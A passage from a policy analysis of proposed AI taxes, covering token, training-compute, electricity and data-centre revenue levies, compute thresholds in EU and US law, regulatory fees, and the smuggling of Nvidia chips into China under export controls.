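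Norm taxes have a different weakness. Suppose the average request uses 1,000 tokens and the authority questions only reports below 800. A developer whose model uses 3,000 could report 900 and escape notice. An honest developer with an unusually efficient model might have to pay for tokens it never used. The authority would also need to know which model was used before it could apply the right norm, and the developer may have misreported the model.

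Irwin and colleagues suggest research into watermarks (hidden statistical patterns in a model's output) and into protected areas of a chip that can confirm what software the chip ran. Either might let an auditor verify the token count without seeing the model's parameters.

For many sales, however, the authority would not need to count tokens. If the tax is 10% of the bill, it only needs to know the size of the bill. If a developer charges a customer $1 million but declares $600,000, the customer's invoice will contradict the developer's tax return. Business customers keep such invoices because they deduct the cost from their own taxable profits. The authority would need to count tokens under a fixed charge like Cuban's, or to tax tokens that a company uses itself or gives away. The count would also matter if different models and languages had different tax rates, as Irwin and colleagues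 propose.

Self-hosting remains a gap in the plan because no cloud company sees it. Irwin and colleagues call it a core problem and suggest research on ways to monitor hardware, including registers of advanced chips.

Their plan also makes this gap less important by taxing only final consumption and exempting AI that businesses use to produce something else. A bank that used a model to assess loans would owe nothing whether it bought tokens or ran its own model, so the tax would give it no reason to self-host. But the tax would do nothing to discourage the bank from replacing its loan officers. Irwin and colleagues present the token tax as a form of robot tax, which is meant to remove the tax advantage of machines over workers. An exemption for business use would leave most of that advantage in place.

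### Would a token tax do more harm than good?

Economists who favour taxing final consumption would exempt businesses so that tax does not build up before a product reaches the customer. Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, points out that many other firms use AI as an input, so a tax on the inputs to AI raises costs all along the chain. If a developer, a software company and a consultancy each paid 3% on the full price of what they sold, with no credit for tax already paid, the customer could pay the tax three times, while a firm that did all three jobs itself would pay it once. The tax would therefore favour large integrated companies, as well as those that can afford their own servers.

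The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposes any tax on AI computing. It argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that higher costs would slow the spread of AI, particularly among small firms, when official projections already put American productivity growth at only 1.4% a year until 2035. That objection is stronger against a 50% tax than against a 2% tax, because a firm would give up a project over a 2% rise in token costs only if it expected little benefit from the project. Irwin and colleagues would also exempt small AI companies and wait to introduce the tax until AI produces large profits.

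ITIF also expects a tax to drive investment abroad. Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, made the same objection to Cuban's plan, calling it "just a tax on U.S. companies". Whether they are right depends on which sales the government taxes. If it taxes only American providers, customers can avoid the tax by buying from foreign ones. A tax on sales to American customers, which the approach of Irwin and colleagues implies, would still apply if the servers moved to Brazil, but the government would have to collect it from foreign sellers, some of whom might not register.

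Foreign governments may also object. When European countries taxed the sales of large digital companies, most of which were American, the United States threatened tariffs in return. Irwin and colleagues therefore suggest that groups of countries introduce a token tax together.

Luckey also warned that the government would build a system to track all AI use and punish people who did not report theirs. Cuban's version gives little cause for that fear, because it exempts models on personal devices and collects the tax from providers. The warning fits H.R. 10044 better, because it would tax companies that use open-weight models to cut jobs. The government would have to find out who runs such models and why, so preventing companies from lawfully avoiding a token tax requires more surveillance.

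Supporters and critics disagree most about whether the tax is needed. ITIF estimates that at most 8% of jobs are at high risk of automation and notes that past technologies did not cause lasting falls in demand for labour. It calculates that labour's share of national income, now about 57%, would have to fall by 5 percentage points in one year before tax revenue declined. That share has fallen by about 0.1% a year over the past 73 years.

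Irwin and colleagues reply that in Britain between 1790 and 1830, output per worker rose rapidly while real wages stagnated. Workers eventually benefited, but many died before then. Governments also depend heavily on taxing wages. The United States expects $1.8 trillion from payroll taxes in 2026 and $404 billion from corporate taxes, according to Bloomberg Government. Both sides argue from past technologies, and neither can show that AI will resemble the one they chose.

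Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports H.R. 10044, argues that the tax will raise little money if AI doesn't destroy jobs but will provide revenue if it does, so it is useful in either case. This is a reasonable answer to ITIF's doubts about unemployment, because the tax rates stay low as long as unemployment is low. Her argument is less convincing about revenue, since higher rates would also encourage firms to leave.

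Gordon and Patel, of the Tax Policy Center, argue that the aims of slowing AI and raising money conflict, because a tax that greatly reduces AI use leaves little to tax. At 2% or 3%, H.R. 10044 would clearly do more to raise money than to slow AI. Casar's office says the bill would save jobs by helping to offset the tax advantage of automation, but a firm that saves half a worker's wage by using AI will not change its mind over a 3% tax on tokens.

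Gordon and Patel would rather tax income from capital more heavily, because they expect most of the gains from AI to go to the owners of companies. They also object that a token tax falls on productive and wasteful uses alike. Casar answered a similar criticism in the New York Times interview by saying that corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI, whereas a tax on AI grows as companies use more of it. But token use may also be unrelated to job losses. A hospital that uses AI to read more scans with the same staff would pay higher prices to its AI provider, just like one that dismissed its radiologists.

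Taxing profits instead of tokens would remove the reason to hide tokens. A firm can't reduce a profit tax by moving AI work from a provider to its own servers, except to the extent that the move changes its costs. But it may move its profits abroad, which large companies already do.

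## Charges tied to training compute, electricity or registration

A token tax applies only once people use a finished model. A government could also charge developers for the compute used to train it, data centres for their electricity, or companies for registering as AI developers. No government appears to tax training compute yet, but the EU, California and New York regulate developers according to how much they use, and their rules give some idea of how a tax authority might count it.

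### Counting the FLOPs in a training run

Squire Patton Boggs describes a FLOP tax as a levy on the compute used to train or run a model, paid by the model's provider. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, explain two ways to estimate the compute used in training. The first starts from the hardware:

FLOPs = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × share of peak speed achieved

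The second starts from the model:

FLOPs = 6 × parameters in use × tokens of training data

The 6 is there because a model performs about two operations per parameter to process a token and then about four more to adjust its parameters.

Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters. The second formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens of training data. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips usually reach 20% to 60% of their peak during training. At 40%, the hardware formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs after 67 days.

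Even when researchers guess some of the inputs, the two methods usually agree within a factor of two. That agreement is close enough to show that a model is far above a regulatory threshold, but calculating a tax bill requires more precision. The EU accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*.

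Suppose a government set a FLOP tax at 10% of the cost of renting the chips. An H100 running at 40% of its peak performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs an hour. If it rents for $2 an hour, the tax would be about 14 cents per 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and Meta would have owed $5.3 million for Llama 3.1. If the rules allowed a 30% margin of error, a developer with that bill could legally report the lowest figure and save $1.6 million.

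Developers could also argue about which FLOPs count. Many use one model to generate training data for another. Erben and colleagues see a case for leaving that compute out because it doesn't directly change the new model's parameters, but the EU's AI Act lists it among the activities that improve a model before release. If a tax left it out, developers would have a reason to describe other work as data generation. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, expects developers to relabel work to avoid the tax under any narrow definition of compute, and objects that a broad definition would tax everything with a processor.

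### Who could check the count?

A cloud company that rents chips to a developer knows how many the developer used and for how long. It could report both to the tax authority, which could estimate the FLOPs without seeing the model. Erben and colleagues prefer this hardware-based method for regulation partly because developers guard these figures less closely than their model designs and training data. But they find it unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators the power to demand cloud companies' records.

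A developer that owns its chips has no outside compute provider to report on it. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring such developers to submit estimates by both methods, keeping a register of large computing clusters, protecting whistleblowers and investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. These measures require staff, and the EU's evaluation unit had 36 when the Commission's enforcement powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

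A large cluster is hard to conceal. Meta's 16,384 chips, at about 1.25 kilowatts each, would draw around 20 megawatts. But neither the number of chips nor the power bill shows how computing hours were split between training and answering customers. If a tax covered only training, a developer could save money by misreporting that split.

### Does more efficient training shrink the base?

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips, an eighth as many as Meta used. Gordon and Patel expect efficiency gains like this to shrink the base of a FLOP tax.

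So far, though, developers have spent what they save through more efficient training on larger models. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. A tax introduced in 2018 would have had a rapidly growing base, even though reaching a given level of ability took less and less compute. The base would shrink only if developers stopped reinvesting those savings or moved their spending to something else.

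If a government taxed only training compute, developers could lawfully owe less by shifting computing to inference, which is the work a model does when it answers a request. Newer models can improve their answers by computing more at that stage, so a developer could train a smaller model and let it work longer on each question. Extending the tax to inference would close that gap, but the authority would then have to keep measuring compute for as long as anyone ran the model.

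Like a fixed charge per token, a fixed charge per FLOP becomes a larger share of the cost of computing as FLOPs get cheaper. Chips typically work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A developer that switched to 8-bit numbers could do the same number of FLOPs in half the time. Its rental cost would halve but its tax would stay the same, so the tax would rise from 10% of the rental cost to 20%.

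### What happens above a compute threshold

The existing laws require safety measures from developers whose models exceed a threshold.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above | 10²⁵ FLOPs | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue threshold for the heavier duties | None | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Main duties | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, secure the model | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs |
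| Reports of serious incidents | Required | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |

The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes both state laws. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

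The EU also uses a lower figure, 10²³ FLOPs, to help determine whether a model counts as general-purpose, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it, and must keep records of how it estimated the compute. Erben and colleagues think a developer would normally know this shortly before the main training run, when it allocates the chips. New York requires a developer's disclosure statement to include its names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not its compute, although the regulator can ask for more.

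### Staying just below the line

A threshold gives a developer a reason to stop just short of it, because crossing it triggers the whole cost of compliance. A charge that rises by the same amount with every FLOP doesn't create this incentive.

Suppose complying with the EU's rules costs a developer $5 million per model. A smooth charge of 50 cents per 10¹⁸ FLOPs would cost the same at the threshold. The table shows how much a developer would save by cutting a training run by 10%.

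| Planned run (FLOPs) | Cost under the threshold rule | Saved by cutting 10% | Cost under the smooth charge | Saved by cutting 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 × 10²⁵ | Nothing | Nothing | $4.5 million | $450,000 |
| 1.05 × 10²⁵ | $5 million | $5 million | $5.25 million | $525,000 |
| 4 × 10²⁵ | $5 million | Nothing | $20 million | $2 million |

Under the threshold rule, only a developer just above the threshold gains from cutting compute, but it gains nearly ten times as much as it would under the smooth charge. False reports also mainly help developers just above the threshold. Meta would have had to hide almost three-quarters of Llama 3.1's compute to get below the EU's threshold, and a comparison of the two methods would probably expose that. A developer with a run of 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP could get below it by reporting the bottom of the 30% margin. A FLOP tax would reward developers of every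 size for understating their compute.

Developers can also stay below a threshold lawfully without giving up much ability. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four techniques identified by Pistillo and Villalobos:

- fine-tuning a smaller model that already exists
- reusing parts of existing models
- expanding an existing model
- using more compute than normal at inference

None of the threshold laws that *Beyond Training* reviews attaches duties to inference.

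Developers could also stay below a compute threshold by merging models. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOPs each and merges them. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest of the ten, for practicality, so the merged model would stay below the EU's threshold despite using 9 × 10²⁵ FLOPs in total. They acknowledge that developers could hide compute this way, but know of no evidence that the practice would become common. A FLOP tax would not have this weakness, since the developer would pay for all ten runs.

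No published study appears to show developers bunching just below a compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) warns that threshold rules could make companies less willing to release models above the threshold, but offers this as a caveat to its forecast, not as a finding. Bunching would be hard to detect because few developers publish their training compute and outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of two.

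Leading developers seem unlikely to limit their training compute to stay below the threshold. Training compute is growing at least fourfold a year, so a company that stayed below would soon fall far behind its competitors. Staying below is also less valuable because the Commission can apply the stricter rules to a model under the threshold if it judges the model capable enough. The temptation is probably greater for smaller developers, for whom $5 million is a large part of the cost of a model.

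### One cent per kilowatt-hour

Electricity is easier to measure than FLOPs. In August 2026, U.S. Representative Andrea Salinas (D-Oregon) introduced H.R. 10102, the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026*, which would tax data centres at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, more than twice Kazakhstan's current levy on cryptocurrency miners. The bill covers any facility that mainly contains equipment for processing, storing or transmitting digital information and has a capacity or peak load above 1 megawatt.

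The tax would raise about $1.76 billion a year, according to *Rep. Salinas Introduces Bill to Tax Data Centers* (Office of Rep. Andrea Salinas, 2026). Five federal funds, including funds for housing, public lands and roads, would share the money equally. At 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, that revenue implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours of use a year, or an average load of 20 gigawatts. The projection uses current consumption, so it doesn't account for the industry's growth or attempts to avoid the tax.

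The tax is small for the owner of an AI chip. A chip that draws 1.25 kilowatts would incur 1.25 cents of tax an hour, or 0.6% of a $2 hourly rental price. Adding 30% for cooling raises the share to 0.8%. Even at a rental price of $1 an hour, the tax would stay below 2%.

An owner would save only about $880 a year by hiding an eight-chip server. Many owners would not need to hide anything, because around 800 such chips, not counting cooling, fit under the 1-megawatt limit. A server room in an office tower or a hospital would probably also escape the charge, because most of the building is used for other things.

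The limit works like a compute threshold. A site just above 1 megawatt would owe tax on all its electricity, about $88,000 a year at full load, while one just below would owe nothing. The bill does not define "facility", so an owner might try to divide a site into several smaller ones with separate power supplies. Dividing a large data centre this way would probably cost more than the tax.

The bill also has no rules on metering or reporting. This matters little for power bought from a utility that sends a monthly invoice. But Salinas's office confirms that the tax also covers power a data centre generates itself, for which there is no utility invoice.

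The tax would probably affect cryptocurrency miners most, because the definition seems broad enough to cover them. A miner who pays 5 cents per kilowatt-hour would pay 20% more for power, which makes up most of a miner's costs. The tax might therefore drive away more Bitcoin mining than AI, although its sponsor presents it as a response to AI.

### Wyden's tax on data-centre revenue

Senator Ron Wyden (D-Oregon) has proposed taxing what data centres earn instead of what they consume. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) outlines a "low single-digit" tax on the gross receipts of companies that operate data centres in the United States. The proposal would also deny new data centres some existing tax breaks, including the immediate write-off of their full cost.

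A company that runs its AI service in its own data centre has no receipts from that data centre, so the largest operators could avoid the tax by keeping their computing in-house. To prevent this, the staff would estimate minimum receipts for each data centre from its costs plus a profit margin, and tax the greater of that minimum and the actual receipts.

Suppose a large company's data centre has annual costs of $2 billion for buildings and chips and $500 million for wages, electricity and rent. With a 20% margin, the minimum taxable amount would be $3 billion, and a 3% tax would come to $90 million even if the company sold no computing to anyone else.

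The minimum would apply mainly to companies with very large data-centre assets (for example, more than $25 billion) and to data centres that mostly serve a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services. Small in-house IT departments would be exempt if their owners sold no AI or cloud services. A medium-sized company that built a large data centre for its own use might also pay nothing, because it would have no receipts and would be too small for the minimum. Firms would therefore have no reason to hide some self-hosting.

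The next table compares the three charges for a chip that rents for $2 an hour.

| Charge | Tax per chip per hour | Share of the rental price |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 10102, without cooling | 1.25 cents | 0.6% |
| 3% tax on receipts | 6 cents | 3% |
| Hypothetical FLOP tax of 14 cents per 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 20 cents while training | 10% |

### Would data centres move abroad?

Critics warn that American taxes would send data centres to other countries. Albrecht expects a compute tax to push training runs to Canada, the Gulf states or anywhere else with cheap power and lower taxes. Leddy reports that analysts at the Tax Foundation, a think tank, worry that withdrawing the write-off would drive investment overseas. She also quotes Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, another think tank, who says that if America blocks data centres, the business will go abroad. But Lincicome was writing about blocking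 data centres, not taxing them, and he expects companies to build them in the United States even without subsidies.

A tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would rarely make it worth moving a data centre abroad. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year would owe about $8.76 million, according to Techstrong IT. That much power can run about 80,000 chips, which would earn $1.4 billion a year at $2 an hour each. If the chips stood idle 1% more of the time in another country, the owner would lose more than it saved in tax. A 10% FLOP tax would be a much stronger reason to move, especially for training, which doesn't need to be near customers.

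Wyden's staff have not decided how to treat foreign data centres that serve American customers. They suggest that many companies may stay because of America's lead in data-centre infrastructure and non-tax barriers to leaving. Under their rule for data centres in space, services to American customers would be taxable.

The AI Act applies to models that companies offer in the EU, wherever the training took place, so moving a training run does not help a developer escape it. A government could tie a FLOP tax to sales in the same way, but it would have to check records from data centres outside its jurisdiction.

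### New York's charge for registering

From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets no dollar amount. It requires developers to pay "in pro rata shares" but doesn't specify whether the shares depend on revenue, compute or the number of developers.

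If the office cost $5 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, each would owe $1 million, or at most 0.2% of its revenue. An equal share is a flat fee, so a developer could not reduce it by hiding compute. It could save money only by staying off the register. If shares depended on compute, a developer could lower its share by understating its compute, and the others would have to make up the difference.

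An unregistered developer risks a penalty of $1,000 a day ($365,000 a year), plus an amount equal to the fees it owes. The state's attorney general can seek larger penalties. A company with more than $500 million in revenue and a well-known model could hardly go unnoticed for long.

### The EU's fee on large platforms

Since 2023, the EU has charged the largest online platforms and search engines a similar fee under the Digital Services Act to cover the cost of supervising them. The European Commission divides its costs among them according to their average monthly users in the EU. A company's fee also depends on whether it makes a profit, and Meta and TikTok each had to pay 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income, according to Foo in *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate*.

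The fees came to €58.2 million in 2024 (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission gathered €58m in fees for supervising digital platforms*) and €54.8 million in 2025. Every company paid the 2025 fee on time, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). But the companies behind Facebook, TikTok, Google, Amazon, Zalando and Stripchat had brought 11 court cases over the fees that were still open in March 2026.

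One dispute is over who should count the users. Platforms publish their own figures, but they calculate them differently, and some keep their methods confidential. The Commission therefore used estimates from two data companies, SensorTower and Similarweb. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the platforms' figures and asked for more information if it doubted them.

In September 2025 the General Court annulled TikTok's fee for 2023 in *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), and it annulled Meta's the same day. The court held that the Commission had good reason to use a common method and did not have to prefer the companies' own numbers. But the method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have set it out in a delegated act, a kind of regulation that the European Parliament and national governments can block, instead of attaching it to each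 company's bill.

The court did not rule on TikTok's complaint that the method treated some platforms unfairly. Tar and Newman (2025), in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*, therefore call the result a procedural win. Neither company got its money back, because the court kept the fees in force while the Commission corrected the procedure. Both cases are now under appeal.

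The platforms paid the fee and openly disputed the count. The Commission doubted that their figures were comparable, but the judgment records no accusation that any company had falsified them. Falsifying them would have achieved little, since the Commission based the fee on other companies' estimates. The fees were also small, averaging about €2.3 million for each of the 24 services on the Commission's list at the end of 2025.

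AI developers would probably also go to court over how a regulator counted their compute, but the regulator would find it harder to get independent figures to use instead of theirs. Data companies can estimate how many people use an app without the platform's help, whereas a training run on a developer's own chips has no outside users to measure. Researchers such as Epoch AI estimate the compute behind well-known models, but they depend heavily on what developers disclose. If those estimates determined a fee, developers would have a reason to disclose less.

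## Chip smuggling and unauthorised model access: response to a fee or to a ban

Some AI use is already hidden, even without a tax on tokens or training compute. The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China, but smugglers bring them in. American agencies also accuse Chinese developers of copying American models on a large scale. Buyers of smuggled chips generally pay more than the manufacturer's price, which suggests they want chips they can't otherwise get. If people hid their AI use mainly to save money, a fee would give many more of them a reason to hide it.

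### Evading a price and evading a ban

Evading a ban may be worth far more than evading a fee, because it gets the buyer a product that nobody would legally sell them, whereas evading a fee saves the fee at most.

Let *p* be the ordinary price of a server, *f* the fee on it, and *v* the most a buyer would pay before settling for a substitute. Let *s* be the extra cost of smuggling it, including the risk of getting caught. If the buyer would be willing to pay the fee, then:

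under a fee, smuggling pays if *s* < *f*

under a ban, smuggling pays if *s* < *v* − *p*

Suppose a server costs $300,000 and a buyer would pay up to $900,000 for it, because the legal alternatives are much slower.

| Rule | Legal cost to the buyer | Smuggling pays if it adds less than |
|---|---|---|
| 3% fee | $309,000 | $9,000 |
| 25% fee | $375,000 | $75,000 |
| Ban | Not for sale | $600,000 |

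A smuggler whose middlemen, transport and risk cost $100,000 a server would make a profit under the ban but go out of business under either fee. The difference between the ban and a fee is smaller if buyers have a good substitute, since *v* is then close to *p*. A fee above $600,000 would have the same effect as a ban, because no buyer would pay it.

A ban and a fee also put different people at risk of penalties. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), so American penalties mostly threaten middlemen outside China. A government that charged its own companies a fee could fine the companies that used hidden chips.

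### The 25% charge on chips for China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, then designed a weaker chip, the H20, that complied with them. China imported almost $18 billion worth before the US government restricted that chip too. Since then, the rules have changed several times:

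| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The US requires a licence to export the H20 |
| July 2025 | The US lifts the H20 restrictions, but China then limits imports |
| 8 December 2025 | President Trump announces that approved Chinese customers may buy the stronger H200, with 25% going to the US government |
| 15 January 2026 | A new licensing rule and a 25% tariff take effect |
| Late August 2026 | Nvidia's first H200 shipments to China become public |
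| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping them |

Under the January rule, officials review applications to export the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, according to *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls. The exporter must show that the sale won't reduce the supply of chips to American customers and that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chip.

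That test lets the government collect its money through a tariff. A Taiwanese company makes the H200, so the chips enter the United States for testing before they go to China. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes Trump's announcement as a revenue-sharing agreement, but Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that the government charges a 25% tariff on covered chips imported for customers outside the country. JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests that a tariff may let the government take its share without breaking a law against charging for export licences.

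The tariff is a percentage charge on each chip, and an exporter can't easily avoid it while keeping the licence. A chip shipped directly from Taiwan to China would avoid the tariff, but the sale would be illegal because the chip would have missed the required test.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report. If the tariff applied to the full sale price, it would have raised about $600 million. The United States had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia did not explain why it had stopped shipping. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company forecast no data-centre revenue from China even as the first chips left.

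In early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large imports, according to Reuters sources cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

The stockpile of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales of $2.4 billion. That would be $4,000 per chip, but servers with eight H200s had sold in China a year earlier for more than $30,000 per chip. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the stockpile as sold, or the sources may have overstated it.

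### How many chips did smugglers move?

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The central estimate is about a third of China's total AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

The researchers estimated the same quantity in two ways. They first added up the chips publicly alleged to have left legitimate supply chains. Twelve cases came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them made up nearly nine-tenths of that. The researchers then lowered the total to account for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. This gave a central estimate of 530,000.

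Their other method started from the Chinese market, where reporters had counted sellers and asked about order sizes. Multiplying the number of sellers by the volume each one handled, and adding chips that bypass such sellers, gave about 700,000 chips.

The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch AI uses a central figure of 25%, influenced partly by detection rates for tax evasion. In a rough version of the calculation, counting half of the largest disputed case and three-quarters of the other large one leaves about 190,000 H100-equivalents, and a further 20% reduction for unreliable reporting leaves about 150,000. The true total is then around 600,000 if investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, 300,000 if they detect half, and 1.5 million if they detect a tenth.

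Other estimates are lower but overlap with this one. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. Epoch AI cites 140,000 as the central figure from that research and builds on the same work in its own method for the Chinese market, so the two estimates are not fully independent. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, also started from the CNAS figure and estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

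China's customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could account for the $3.2 billion gap, but two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different ways of classifying goods or recording where they came from.

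Individual purchases are easier to confirm and much smaller. C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. These counts include only chips named explicitly in documents.

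### The main cases and Huang's testimony

In the largest prosecution, American authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro on 19 March 2026. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that prosecutors accuse him and two colleagues of conspiring to divert Nvidia servers to China in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege a total of $2.5 billion, but explicitly state in the indictment only that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025. A second case in March 2026 concerned $170 million.

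The other large case in Epoch AI's count is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to only some 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving 50,000 unaccounted for. Nobody has shown where those chips went, so Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none, some or all of them reached China.

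Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling.

Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. Both statements could be true even if smuggling were very large, because they concern what Huang and Nvidia believed about customers. The admission matters because Nvidia has a commercial interest in looser controls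 and little to gain from exaggerating the problem, but it doesn't help us choose between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

### What buyers paid

Epoch AI suggests that smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one alleged case, chips worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $103 million. In another, chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million, a markup of 28%.

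Households in Charlottesville dumped rubbish to pay less than the official price. A Chinese company that pays double the official price for a smuggled server would presumably have bought from Nvidia if it could.

The 28% markup, though, is only slightly above the American charge of 25%, and if the deal made a profit, the smuggler's costs must have been less than the markup. A smuggler that efficient might be able to stay in business just by evading a 25% charge. H.R. 10044 would charge only 2% or 3% on AI services. A comparable charge on a $30,000 chip would be $600 or $900, far below the markup in either case.

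Some buyers would not qualify for a licence at any price. C4ADS reports that most of the universities and institutes it identified have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. A fee would not change their choice, because they can't legally pay it.

Large companies also bought products that the ban does not cover. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million units of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules. At list price, the orders exceeded $35 billion, many times the value of any smuggling case. This lawful avoidance resembles a household moving waste from the paid bag to the free recycling bin.

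### Did smuggling fall when buyers could pay?

The best comparison would follow one chip from a ban to a period when anyone could buy it for a fee, but neither the H20 nor the H200 quite provides this.

| Period | What Chinese companies could buy | Evidence on smuggling |
|---|---|---|
| April–July 2025 | No H20s without a licence; stronger chips banned | More than $1 billion of chips smuggled, according to the Financial Times |
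| After July 2025 | H20s allowed by the US but restricted by China | Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall at first |
| August–October 2026 | H200s with a 25% charge, for approved buyers and in quantities that China allowed | Small numbers of H200s arrived by indirect routes; unofficial prices rose |

The unofficial market for the H20 seemed to weaken when the United States lifted its restrictions on the chip, which fits the idea that bans cause smuggling. Epoch AI doesn't know whether that market recovered after China restricted H20 imports.

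But Epoch AI estimates that B200s, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, made up about 55% of the smuggled chips in the Financial Times' $1 billion figure for the period of the H20 ban. B200s were banned before, during and after the restrictions on the H20. Some buyers may have turned to them because they could no longer get H20s, but others may have wanted the best chip on the market. The Super Micro indictment describes diversions of B200s starting in April 2025, the month the H20 ban began, so the effects of the new rule and the new chip are hard to separate.

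Epoch AI's quarterly estimates can't settle this either. For the months of the ban, Epoch assumed that the largest sellers could handle up to 40,000 chips a year instead of 12,000, because the Financial Times had reported on one very large seller. A higher estimate for those months therefore partly reflects that assumption. The annual figures are more useful but don't isolate the ban's effect. The estimated number of smuggled chips rose from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, while their combined computing power tripled because smugglers moved to more powerful chips.

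The H200 is closer to a test of a fee, but China's import restrictions make the fee's effect hard to isolate. By the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) on the unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier. A 25% charge on the earlier price of about 2 million yuan would have added 500,000 yuan, but the price rose by about 4 million, so the charge can't explain most of the increase. Beijing's restrictions and growing demand for computing power are more likely causes.

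Under these restrictions, an H200 can pass its test in the United States, incur the 25% tariff and be held legally in Hong Kong, yet still be smuggled into mainland China without Beijing's approval. Whoever brings it in evades a Chinese ban but saves nothing on the American tariff.

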